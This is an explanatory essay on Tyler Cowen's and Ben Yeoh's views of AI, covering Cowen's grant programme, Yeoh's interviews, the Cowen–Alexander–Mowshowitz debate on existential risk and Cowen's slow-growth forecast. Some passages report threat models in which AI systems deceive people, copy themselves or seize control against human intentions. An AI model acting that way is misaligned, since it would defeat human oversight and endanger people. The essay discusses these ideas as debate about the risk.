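# Ben Yeoh and Tyler Cowen on AI progress and AI risk

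## Ben Yeoh, Tyler Cowen and the record of their exchanges

Ben Yeoh is a London investor and playwright who hosts the interview podcast *Ben Yeoh Chats*. Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University, co-founder of the economics blog *Marginal Revolution* and host of the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Cowen doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity and expects it to change the economy slowly. Yeoh has asked researchers, company founders and policy writers about AI, and some of his guests have received grants from Cowen.

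Three terms come up throughout these conversations. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though people disagree about what qualifies.

### Yeoh's work

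On the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, Yeoh says that he invests, gives out microgrants, podcasts, backs start-ups as an angel investor and makes theatre. His main job is managing pension money. In a forum post about his grants, he said that most of the money came from that job, and that he also earned from plays, other writing and an investment textbook. He added that he did not particularly identify as an effective altruist, and that his podcast had hosted both friends and critics of the movement.

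AI is one of many subjects on *Ben Yeoh Chats*. The episode list for 2023 to 2025 includes a war reporter in Kyiv, a priest from Liverpool, a physicist on free will and an education writer on video refereeing in football. AI has nonetheless become more prominent. On the show's home page, Yeoh recommends four episodes to newcomers in 2026. His notes list AI among the topics of three of them, and the fourth is about Chinese food.

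### Cowen's work

Cowen and the economist Alex Tabarrok started their blog, Marginal Revolution, in August 2003, and marked its anniversary in *Celebrating Marginal Revolution's 20th Anniversary* (2023), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. The blog is named after a change in the 1870s, when economists began to explain prices by the value of one more unit of a good. In March 2026 Cowen published a free online monograph on that history, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, along with an AI version that readers can question. In the last chapter, he asks what will replace marginalist thinking. On the blog New Savanna, *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) presents the book as a surrender to the machines, and describes Cowen as lamenting that the intuitions economists drew from marginalism no longer seem to work. Whether or not "surrender" is fair,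 Cowen expects AI to upend his own discipline, and his doubts are about catastrophe and speed rather than AI's importance.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason that Cowen directs, produces his podcast. He released 36 episodes in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to the Conversations with Tyler (2025) retrospective. New episodes were still appearing in November 2026. The Economist, in *Tyler Cowen, the man who wants to know everything* (2025), called him Silicon Valley's favourite economist. His opinions about AI matter beyond economics partly because some of the people who build it listen to him.

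### One question from Cowen

Yeoh's episode listings from April 2021 to March 2026 include no interview with Cowen. Cowen's views on AI have to come from his own writing and other people's programmes, while Yeoh's transcripts contain the reactions of Yeoh and his guests.

Yeoh and Cowen came closest to a direct exchange in 2021, when Yeoh was about to interview Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner had entered Columbia University at 15 and had just graduated top of his class, as valedictorian. Yeoh publicly invited questions, and Cowen asked whether it was efficient to be a valedictorian.

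In *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*, a transcript on Yeoh's website, Then Do Better, Aschenbrenner said he had perhaps kept studying past the point of diminishing returns, when research, blogging or reading on his own would have taught him more. But he also argued that the last stretch of effort can be worthwhile even when each step before it is not, because rising from fourth in the class to third brings almost nothing, while reaching first brings a title. He also believed in habits of excellence for their own sake. On the other hand, he said, a student at the very top of a group is probably in the wrong group, because people learn most from peers when they are somewhere in the middle.

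Cowen's one question was about education. Yeoh thought it was natural for an economist to ask but "slightly the wrong question", because efficiency may not be the only goal. He wondered whether a university does more good by separating its best tenth or by letting them raise everyone else, and said he had no answer. Existential risk came up later in the conversation, when Aschenbrenner disputed Cowen's view of how long civilisation is likely to last.

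### A borrowed game

Cowen's influence on the format of Yeoh's show is easier to document. In overrated/underrated, an interview game that listeners associate with Cowen, the host names a thing and the guest says whether people value it too highly or too little. Yeoh played it with Aschenbrenner "in honour of Tyler". Using an idea from one of Aschenbrenner's tweets, the two also guessed after each answer what an imaginary "Phantom Tyler" would say.

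Some of their guesses had a firmer basis than others. Yeoh and Aschenbrenner both thought people underrated the risk of biological warfare, and they guessed that Cowen would agree. On inflation, Aschenbrenner could draw on Cowen's statement that he expected it to stay higher for a while but not to get out of control. Yeoh remembered that Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* treats gross domestic product as an imperfect measure, but he could not say which way Cowen would vote. For Berlin, they reasoned from Cowen's enthusiasm for travel and the time he had spent in Germany in his twenties. "Maybe we'll have to ask him," Yeoh said. The game is affectionate and shows how closely both men had read Cowen, but their guesses are not evidence of what he thinks.

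Yeoh again used the round "in honour of Tyler Cowen" in February 2022, with Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That November he borrowed questions from Cowen for Saloni Dattani, who writes about global health. The round has since become a regular feature. In the *Ben Yeoh Chats* listings for early 2026, one guest's items include champagne, height and coconut oil. By October 2026 the items included AGI and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its own successors), in Yeoh's *Alex Petropoulos* (2026).

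These ratings compare the guest's opinion with what the guest believes other people think, so they depend on which people the guest has in mind. Aschenbrenner called inflation "underrated" relative to economists on Twitter and "overrated" relative to Bitcoin enthusiasts who expected hyperinflation. A guest can therefore call a risk underrated while thinking it small, or overrated while thinking it one of the most serious there is.

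Yeoh also cites Cowen in his show notes. For a 2023 episode on the philosopher Derek Parfit, he quoted Cowen's praise of the biography under discussion. In other notes from that year, he criticized effective altruism and referred readers to Cowen and the philosopher Larry Temkin for deeper critiques.

### Emergent Ventures and Yeoh's microgrants

Yeoh was writing about Cowen by December 2018, at first about grant funding rather than AI. In *Moon-shot Impact ventures*, on his site Then Do Better, he recommended Emergent Ventures, the grant programme Cowen had launched at Mercatus that year to back promising people and projects. Yeoh liked it as a way to fund ideas that would otherwise go unfunded, and expected grant decisions to depend heavily on the person.

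Yeoh reproduced Cowen's own rules. Applicants write at most 1,500 words. Cowen reads every application himself and takes advice from referees, but no committee filters out the "crazy" ideas. Winners usually have to write only a report of a page or two about a year later. Some awards are fellowships, with time in residence at Mercatus, and others are grants, paid at once or in a few stages. Projects may make a profit. Cowen invited applicants to think of the scheme as a bet on his personal judgment.

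By May 2019, Cowen had raised more than $4.25 million for the programme, including $1 million from the technology investor Peter Thiel's foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019). In a later questionnaire for funders, Cowen called small grants for early-stage projects a priority and said the programme did not advertise, to avoid getting too many applications.

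Some of the money has gone to AI. Cowen announced a special tranche in April 2022 to find talented AI researchers in emerging economies, according to the EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures* entry. He has also funded work on AI safety, though he doubts that AI will end in disaster. The 34th group of winners, which he listed on Marginal Revolution, included a 16-year-old in Singapore working on AI safety.

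Aschenbrenner told Yeoh that his own grant had involved little procedure. He had written a paper on existential risk and economic growth. Cowen liked it, posted it on his blog and asked anyone who knew the author to tell him to get in touch. While they were exchanging emails, Cowen asked whether Aschenbrenner could come to Washington that day for a conference. Aschenbrenner travelled down from New York and found a room full of grant winners. Cowen told him that he had to have a grant too, to make it fair. Aschenbrenner thought the people he met through the programme were worth almost more than the money.

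The story shows that the method is fast. Its obvious weakness is that a programme that relies on one man's judgment will favour people who come to his attention. The programme does not seem to have made Aschenbrenner agree with Cowen. *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*, Aschenbrenner's notice of the interview, lists "what Tyler Cowen gets wrong" among its attractions.

Yeoh runs a much smaller scheme of the same kind from his earnings. Yeoh (2022) announced one award in *ThenDoBetter Grant winner*, to Otto Kgosiemang in Botswana for community outreach and travel. Yeoh compared his scheme with Emergent Ventures while talking to Aschenbrenner, and remarked that he was not as famous as Cowen. He reasoned that good ideas often start with individuals, and that too little funding reaches them. He thought donors who want to spend only thirty seconds on the decision should rely on someone who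 has already done the work.

### How Yeoh interviews

Both men have interviewed Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck*, a book about China and America. Cowen's 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other*, covered a ten-day itinerary for Yunnan and the relative merits of Beijing and Shanghai, and the episode notes describe his questions as "hyper-specific". Yeoh's questions are longer and looser. He often includes a theory of his own, or offers two or three possible answers before the guest has spoken. When he asked Wang about AI in his 2026 episode, *Dan Wang*, he complained that the debate has no middle road.

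Yeoh's *Kanjun Qiu* (2023) shows this habit clearly. It is an interview from January, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Qiu, who ran the AI research company Generally Intelligent, told Yeoh that progress had come faster than she and her co-founder had expected, and that she wanted a theory that could predict a model's behaviour from its data and training procedure. She said that engineers had made bridges and nuclear plants safe by understanding how they work, and that neural networks would need the same kind of understanding.

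Yeoh then asked Qiu how worried she was about alignment and rogue AI, meaning a powerful system acting against people's intentions. He said some people devote their careers to the problem while others are unconcerned, and asked whether the risk was small but real or overstated. Qiu took neither side and said the risk was that nobody knows how the models will develop. Because complex systems produce behaviour their designers did not plan, she could not rule out that a model would one day try to deceive people, and she thought it good that researchers study the possibility.

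Yeoh did not follow up by asking how likely she thought deception was, what test would reveal it, or what her company would do if it found any. He agreed, said that we may understand less than half of how the brain works, and moved on to trauma and a therapy that uses eye movements.

Qiu compared trauma to overfitting, in which a model fits its old data too closely and performs badly in new conditions. She said therapy retrains a person by reaching the old memory, supplying evidence from the person's present life, and letting the memory update. She used these steps to explain why different therapies fail at different points. Yeoh told her to write it up as an essay, then asked whether animals suffer trauma and whether dinosaurs did. He also asked why the Greeks and Romans never invented the randomised trial, almost the same question he had put to Aschenbrenner in 2021.

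In the middle of this, Qiu brought up AI again. She said that understanding people matters for safety because someone has to work out which values to align a system to. Yeoh replied, "Exactly," but then asked about the animals.

Yeoh's curiosity draws out ideas that an interviewer with narrower interests would miss. The account of therapy is the most developed argument in this part of the conversation. In the same part, someone building AI says clearly that they are uncertain about its risks, but Yeoh does not press them on it.

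## Cowen's doubts about AI catastrophe and the replies to them

Qiu had told Yeoh that nobody knew how AI models would develop. Cowen started from the same ignorance in 2023 and reached a much more cheerful conclusion. He was replying to the AI doom argument: that AI more capable than people will probably escape control and kill or disempower humanity. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, gave his answer in an essay that had first appeared on Marginal Revolution as "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

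1. Nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology. People at the start of printing, or of fossil fuels, had no real idea what would follow.
2. Any particular future that people describe for AI, extinction included, is therefore unlikely.
3. Earlier radical technologies did great harm and were still worth having.
4. Americans have lived through a long calm, with little physical danger and no radical technological change. It is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
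5. If America holds back, China will go ahead, and governments will not manage to agree on a halt.

Cowen concludes that America should "take the plunge".

Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine. He supports work on alignment but advises against debating the AI doom argument on its own terms. He thinks people who reason about the future from scratch become gloomier the longer they go on, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together. At some point, he writes, a person's "inner Hayekian" has to take over, a reference to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no single mind can gather the knowledge scattered through a society.

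This warning about a bias is reasonable, but it comes with no estimate of the bias's size, so readers who accept it still have to decide how much less to trust long chains of argument.

### Does ignorance make disaster unlikely?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought that Cowen had gone straight from having no idea what would happen to assuming that things would be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, he called this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" and tried several ways to reason from the first position to the second.

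Perhaps Cowen is relying on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, and none has killed everybody. Alexander replied with a different series: about a dozen times, a species in the human line gave rise to a more intelligent one, and the older species disappeared. The inventions suggest a risk near 0% and the species a risk near 100%. His example is shaky because an ancestral population can turn into its successor without anyone wiping it out. Still, relying on either series requires an argument that AI resembles it more than the other, and Cowen mostly assumes that AI resembles printing and fire.

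Cowen may instead be counting possibilities. If AI could lead to a hundred different futures and people die out in one of them, the risk looks like 1%. Alexander imagines an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion, and someone could keep adding harmless stories until the deadly one seemed negligible. Adding stories would not make the ship any safer, because they are not all equally likely or equally specific.

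Alexander also rejected the idea that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. He recalled doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people before anyone had studied the question. He estimated a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put it at 5% to 10%. He complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean any of these numbers. The complaint is fair, because a 5% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of caution and a one-in-a-million chance might not.

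Alexander overreaches in Astral Codex Ten when he writes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Under that rule, the answer depends on how people word the statement. A person who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50% to human extinction, 50% to permanent rule by machines over living people, and 50% to permanent rule by people. At most one of these can happen, yet the probabilities add up to 150%. Total ignorance therefore doesn't support a high estimate any more than a low one. Alexander found much the same fault in counting stories about the starship.

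Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, answered Cowen's essay almost line by line and tried to give reasons for expecting disaster. He argues that a prediction can be useful without being detailed. An early observer of fire could not have foreseen human history, but might have guessed that people would harness more of nature, multiply, and destroy much of what other animals value. His argument about AI is just as general. People are building systems that will be smarter and faster than they are and easy to copy, and somebody will give such a system an ambitious goal. Control over the future helps with almost any ambitious goal, so a system that can take control will do so by default, and most goals leave no particular place for human beings.

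If Mowshowitz is right, many different scenarios end in extinction, so Cowen cannot dismiss it as one scenario among hundreds. Cowen treats survival as the default and wants a reason to expect anything else, while Mowshowitz starts from the opposite assumption and asks what would have to go right for people to survive. Their dispute depends on whether advanced AI will pursue goals single-mindedly and whether people could correct it in time. General remarks about unpredictability cannot settle these questions. Mowshowitz does not settle them either, partly because he leaves most of the technical arguments out of his reply.

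In an EconTalk conversation that he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen argued that people worried about AI catastrophe needed a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. He later asked for a formal model of the danger and for signs of it in market prices.

A formal model would require its author to state every assumption, and critics could find out which ones the result depends on, though the model would not show that the danger is real. Market prices are harder to interpret. Investors who expected the world to end soon would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates ought to rise. But nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so traders have little incentive to study the question, and a 5% chance of catastrophe some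 decades away might hardly move prices. Calm markets are therefore some evidence against imminent doom, but weak evidence against the kind of risk Alexander describes.

Cowen was blunter in an interview with Jon Baskin for the magazine The Point. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world "or turn us into paper clips". The paper clips come from a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal with unlimited power.

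### Old inventions, rivals and the choice to wait

Mowshowitz agrees with much of what Cowen says about the past. He thinks that almost every major invention has been good for people, and that most suppressed technologies would have been good too. His exceptions include biological weapons and research that makes viruses more dangerous. But he regards printing presses and engines as tools that people direct, and advanced AI as a new source of intelligence that may direct itself. The historical record is also limited as evidence, because only survivors write history and they will always find that humanity came through its earlier inventions.

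Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that the period of calm is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty whether or not they build AI. He says the useful question is whether they "get something" in return. Mowshowitz accepts that AI will advance, and in 2023 he had no hope of preventing the next large model. But if everyone will have to board some plane eventually, he would use the time before then to make planes safer. Cowen's argument shows that standing still is impossible, but it doesn't show that AI development is equally dangerous at every speed.

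Cowen ends his essay with an appeal to character which, like the replies to it, has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. He argues that a civilisation that turns away from more intelligence lacks confidence, and that Americans built or tolerated a decentralised society so that they could take such risks. Alexander joked that American society is in fact designed to strangle innovation, and that this habit might for once save the world. Mowshowitz said he wanted a civilisation that tries to survive.

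The rivalry with China matters more to Cowen's conclusion than its place in the essay suggests. In a December 2022 talk on effective altruism at the University of St Andrews, he said he could see the case for stopping AI if somebody had a magic wand that would stop it everywhere. Nobody has one, and he regards the United Nations as powerless. He thinks the real choice is whether America or China comes first, and he wants it to be America. So he could recommend going ahead even if he thought the risk considerable.

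He was also gloomy about alignment in that talk. He argued that even if researchers succeeded in 97% of cases, which he thought nobody seriously expected, the other 3% could copy themselves and take over if AI is powerful enough to destroy everything. He even suspected that people preoccupied with alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it could do. His pessimism fits oddly with the essay from a few months later. Someone who believes that one failure among many successes could be fatal has a reason to want fewer powerful systems, or slower ones, unless he is confident that AI will not become that powerful.

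On China, Mowshowitz separates what people should do from what they should expect. In his example, whose numbers he does not endorse, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds the most advanced AI quickly, and a 75% chance if China does. America might then be right to go first, but the 50% risk would remain, and he objects to treating it as almost zero just because nobody can calculate it. He also doubted that China could make real progress on its own, which looks much weaker as a claim now that Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download. Cowen's premise about rivals has held up better than his others, and it supports his policy without changing the chance of disaster.

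### How long civilisation lasts

At St Andrews, Cowen made a different argument about existential risk that had little to do with AI. He thought nuclear war was a larger danger than AGI, and said he was at least fifty times more worried about it than some effective altruists he knew. He thought the chance in any single year was very low, but that it added up over time, making something like a major nuclear war quite likely within a thousand years. He also expected powerful weapons to become cheaper, so more people could use them. Because he expected the world as we know it to last less than a thousand years, he saw little point in planning for trillions of people spread across the galaxy. He compared such hopes to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

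A hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. If the rate stays constant at h, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n and the expected wait is 1/h years. A rate of 0.2% a year gives an expected wait of 500 years, and 0.1% gives 1,000. The actual wait could be much shorter or longer than these averages. The chance of surviving a full thousand years is about 37% at a rate of 0.1% and about 14% at 0.2%. An expected wait of a million years would require an annual risk of one in a million.

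Cowen forecasts a thousand years ahead here, though he tells people who worry about AI not to do the same for AI. He could reply that a hazard rate covers a whole class of events and doesn't involve a detailed story about any of them. Mowshowitz could say the same about his own case for AI risk.

Leopold Aschenbrenner disputed Cowen's time horizon on Yeoh's podcast in June 2021, a year and a half before the St Andrews talk. In his own summary, he says Cowen is wrong about "the lifespan of civilization". The episode notes, in Metacast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on existential risk, German Culture, Valedictorian efficiency* (2021), contrast a horizon of 700 years with one of millions, and link the importance of the growth rate to which horizon is chosen. If humanity has about 700 years left, reaching a given level of wealth fifty years sooner lets people enjoy it for a noticeably larger part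 of the remaining time. If humanity could have millions of years, those fifty years hardly matter, and a small reduction in extinction risk is worth far more.

Aschenbrenner had already written a paper on existential risk and growth, the one that led to his grant from Cowen. In his model, an economy produces ordinary consumption, C, and safety, H. The hazard rate is

δ = k × C^ε ÷ H^β

where k is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β how strongly safety reduces it. If the economy doubles and both kinds of output double with it, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β). When ε is larger than β, growth on its own makes the world more dangerous.

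But a richer society can change how it divides its output. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and staying alive becomes more valuable, so they put more of their workers and scientists into safety. With moderate values of ε and β, the hazard rate first rises and later falls towards zero. The dangerous period is when humanity has powerful technology but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth raises the risk at first but gets humanity through this period sooner, and in the model it improves the overall chances of survival. If ε is far larger than β, no amount of safety spending can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

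Humanity's long-term chances are much better if the hazard rate falls. If, for illustration, the risk started at 0.2% a year and halved every century, the annual risks would add up to about 29% over all future time, and the chance that humanity never suffers the catastrophe would be about 75%. If the risk stayed at 0.2%, that chance would be zero. Cowen's estimate of less than a thousand years therefore depends on his belief that the danger will stay level or grow as weapons get cheaper. Aschenbrenner gives a reason why the danger might fall instead.

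His model has weaknesses as a guide to policy. In the model, a planner divides the economy's output sensibly, but a real company or country that takes a global risk bears only a small part of the harm. The model also treats safety as something people can buy in steadily growing amounts. Mowshowitz fears that protections against advanced AI will work until they matter most and then fail, in which case wealth that arrives afterwards would not help. Still, this is roughly the sort of formal model of existential risk that Cowen has asked for. It supports his enthusiasm for growth but undermines his belief that civilisation has only centuries left.

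AI was a small part of the episode. According to the timestamps in the Metacast notes, Yeoh and Aschenbrenner spent about a minute and a half on AI risk and then more than twelve minutes on falling birth rates, which Aschenbrenner considered an underrated danger. He also said that AI might be less transformative than some people thought.

Three years later, Aschenbrenner expected AI to advance much faster than he had in 2021. By then he had joined OpenAI, worked on its team for controlling AI more intelligent than people, and left to start an investment firm focused on AGI. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* presents him as predicting AGI in 2027, based on larger training runs and "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He also expected America and China to race for superintelligence, and on that subject he had moved closer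 to Cowen's view.

### Yeoh and his guests on rogue AI

Yeoh has asked several guests to rate rogue AI. He asked Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress about it in the same round as carbon taxes, crypto and remote working. He asked Stephan Guyenet, a neuroscientist who studies obesity and has worked on projects for the charity evaluator GiveWell, about it after climate change and nuclear war. Yeoh's notes for both episodes list the items but not the ratings. Stapp's work gives some idea of his priorities in early 2022. His institute, which has Cowen's support, looked for problems that were important, solvable and short of researchers. Then Do Better's *Alec Stapp* indicates that the catastrophic risk it took up was pandemics, and that it also worked on immigration and the way science is organised.

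The statistician David Spiegelhalter gave Yeoh a clearer opinion while explaining that some risks have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. In Yeoh's summary, Spiegelhalter called AI an extreme existential risk but "perhaps over rated". He also described Cromwell's law, a rule in statistics against giving any real event a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because there may always be something that nobody has thought of. Cowen follows the rule when he calls extinction a distant possibility, and Alexander follows it with his estimate of 33%, so the rule doesn't settle most of the argument.

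Yeoh gave his own opinion in the Qiu interview, long after she had answered his question about rogue AI. He said that whenever he meets longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, he thinks they overrate existential risks. He added that they probably do so because everyone else underrates those risks, and guessed that the truth lay in between. Like Cowen, he gave no number, and a midpoint between the two groups' views is only as reliable as the reasons for each view.

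Longtermists often rank choices by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Yeoh asked Qiu to imagine a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so someone who strictly follows this method would keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by about 22%, but the chance that the world still exists is roughly one in 840. Yeoh objects to a formula that recommends this bet, and his objection also applies to anyone who would repeatedly accept a small risk of extinction for faster progress.

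## Why Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth slowly

Whether faster progress is worth some danger depends partly on how much faster it would be. Cowen thinks AI will add about half a percentage point a year to American economic growth, while some people who build AI expect growth of 10% a year or more.

Cowen doubted forecasts of very high growth before ChatGPT existed. In Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), he replied to a forecast that American growth could pass 20% within ten years. He wrote that electricity, mass consumption and new means of travel had created a different world in the fifty years after 1870, but that he knew of no extreme growth figures from that time.

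Cowen first gave his full argument in October 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him at the Progress Conference. In February 2025 he wrote it out in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, where he stressed that he was optimistic about the technology itself.

### Cost disease

Cost disease is the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to become more expensive and take up a larger share of spending. A string quartet still needs four players and about as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. But musicians could take other jobs, so when workers elsewhere become more productive and better paid, concert promoters have to pay musicians more too, and ticket prices rise. If people keep buying tickets, more of their money goes to a sector whose productivity has hardly grown.

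As a hypothetical example, suppose AI makes a fifth of the economy grow 20% a year while the rest grows 1%. Total growth is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8%. Now suppose the fast sector's products become so cheap that they account for only 5% of spending. The sector still grows 20% a year, but total growth falls to 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.95%. If spending on the fast sector shrank by a tenth each year relative to other spending, its share would take about 15 years to fall from 20% to 5%.

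The share could also rise. If AI produced new things that people wanted enough to spend half their money on, total growth would be 10.5%. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) therefore list continued high spending on automated goods among the conditions for very fast growth. They think the conditions will probably not all hold.

Cowen told Patel that slow sectors already make up about half of the American economy. He guessed 18% for government consumption, almost 20% for health care and 6% to 7% for education, plus an unspecified amount for nonprofits. Some of this is double counting, because public schools belong to both government and education, and many hospitals are nonprofits. In a May 2026 talk in New York, he put the share at 40% to 50%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*.

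Slow growth in half of the economy doesn't by itself explain Cowen's forecast that AI will add only half a percentage point to annual growth. If that half kept growing 2% a year and the other half sped up from 2% to 10%, total growth would be 6%. For AI to add only half a point, the other half would have to grow just 3% a year. So Cowen also needs a reason why AI would do so little for ordinary businesses.

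Patel doubted that cost disease would apply. He said it arises because workers are scarce, and that AI could give every barbershop and restaurant, as well as Google, a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a wider problem. When one of an economy's inputs becomes plentiful, shortages of the others matter more. His argument then depends more on these shortages than on wages, and they can hold back ordinary businesses too.

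### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Cowen imagines AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs. The number of new medicines would still depend on how quickly the US Food and Drug Administration approved them. If, for example, research on a drug took four years and trials and approval took eight, research at ten times the speed would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant research would cut it only to eight. AI could still help by finding candidates that fail their trials less often.

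Cowen adds a more extreme version, the O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, the worst performer sets the level for everyone. He expects people to become the worst performers wherever they work with AI, so much of the extra intelligence in each new AI model will be wasted on them.

As an example of a problem plainly not caused by a lack of intelligence, Cowen told Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water. He also recommended sitting in on a committee at a middling state university while it plans how to use AI in its courses. By July 2025, his list of possible bottlenecks included energy, regulation, data and human stupidity, according to a passage from The Economist in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025).

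Patel asked what would happen if the world's workforce doubled. Cowen was not sure that growth would change noticeably. He thinks the quality of the best people and institutions matters more than the number of people, and pointed to Renaissance Florence, which had about 60,000 inhabitants. But he accepted that a world with a tenth of today's population could not sustain today's economy, and argued that losing people does more harm than adding people does good. His evidence was that companies and nonprofits often collapse when they shrink. This is weak evidence for an important part of his argument, because the case for explosive growth depends largely on adding workers.

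### Slow adoption

Cowen often compares AI with electricity, which he says took up to forty years to diffuse, or spread from invention to ordinary use. American factories began to switch to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the change was complete only in the 1940s, according to Senate testimony by Rinehart (2026). *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* (2024) explains that factory owners had lined up their machines along a central power shaft, and that to get the full benefit of electricity they had to buy motors and also rearrange the machines to suit the flow of materials.

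Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, though still slowly. In Sana's 2026 interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen told the company's founder, Joel Hellermark, that hardly anyone knows how to rebuild an organisation around AI. He thinks managers will find it very hard to tell a 40-year-old employee to relearn an entire job. In many cases new companies will have to displace old ones, which can take a generation.

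Cowen told Patel that he trusts AI experts on what AI will be able to do, and people who study diffusion on how fast others will adopt it. This division is sensible, but it works less well if AI, unlike the electric motor, can do some of the work of adoption, such as redesigning a factory around itself.

### Half a percentage point

Cowen's estimate of how much AI will raise economic growth has barely changed. He told Patel that AI would add "something like half a percentage point a year", and wrote in 2025 that this was "very much a guess". In his May 2026 talk, he forecast growth of 2.5% instead of 2%. In July, in TBPN's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Think America Should Ban Chinese AI Models* (2026), he expected half a point "and maybe a bit more".

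Cowen supports the guess with two pieces of history. American growth has stayed close to 2% a year through enormous technological changes, and although he cannot fully explain why, he distrusts forecasts far from that rate. He also says that better software and inventory management raised productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits broadband with about one point of extra growth in the late 1990s, twice Cowen's figure. Cowen agrees that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s, but he keeps the half-point figure because he thinks people's ability to use the technology limits the gains.

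Growth of 2.5% a year instead of 2% would leave income about 16% higher after 30 years, multiplying it by 2.10 rather than 1.81. Cowen said in New York that the extra growth would keep America's $39 trillion national debt manageable. Yet a 16% gain seems small compared with his prediction to Hellermark that people will feel they have lived in two completely different worlds.

Cowen argues that growth statistics miss much of what a radical technology does. If AI produces a cure for pancreatic cancer, the price of a cure falls from infinity to some finite sum, and nobody knows how to turn that into a growth rate. He therefore predicts that measured growth will rise slightly and that life will change enormously, but gross domestic product (GDP) figures can test only the first prediction.

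Small differences in annual growth quickly compound into large differences in income, so Moll and Imas advise people to ask first how rich they expect a country to be in 15 years. The table shows the answer implied by several forecasts and by scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, assuming each growth rate holds for all 15 years.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth a year | Size of the economy after 15 years (today = 1) |
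|---|---|---|
| Cowen | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Anthropic, "substantial" | 5.4% | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | 15.4% | 8.6 |
| Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, as a possibility | 30% | 51 |

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Their baseline is still well above Cowen's, so someone can reject an economic explosion and still think he expects too little growth.

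### If AI does the slow work too

Most of the bottlenecks Cowen describes are people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered AI that could replace human labour broadly, including in managing companies and doing research. The AI workforce could expand rapidly, which they argue could bring back increasing returns, meaning that a larger economy gets more from each addition to it. They concluded that growth could plausibly become about ten times as fast, and that none of nine counterarguments, including regulation and bottlenecks, decisively ruled this out.

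Moll and Imas agree that economic theory allows it. Normally a country gets less and less from each extra machine because it has a limited number of workers. If machines can do the work themselves, that limit disappears. In the simplest case, output is A × K, where K is the amount of capital and A is what each unit produces in a year. The economy then grows at

g = s × A − d

where s is the share of output that people invest and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. With s at 25%, d at 5% and A at 0.6, growth is 10% a year. With A at 0.33 it is only about 3%, so full automation brings very fast growth only if the automated economy is also very productive.

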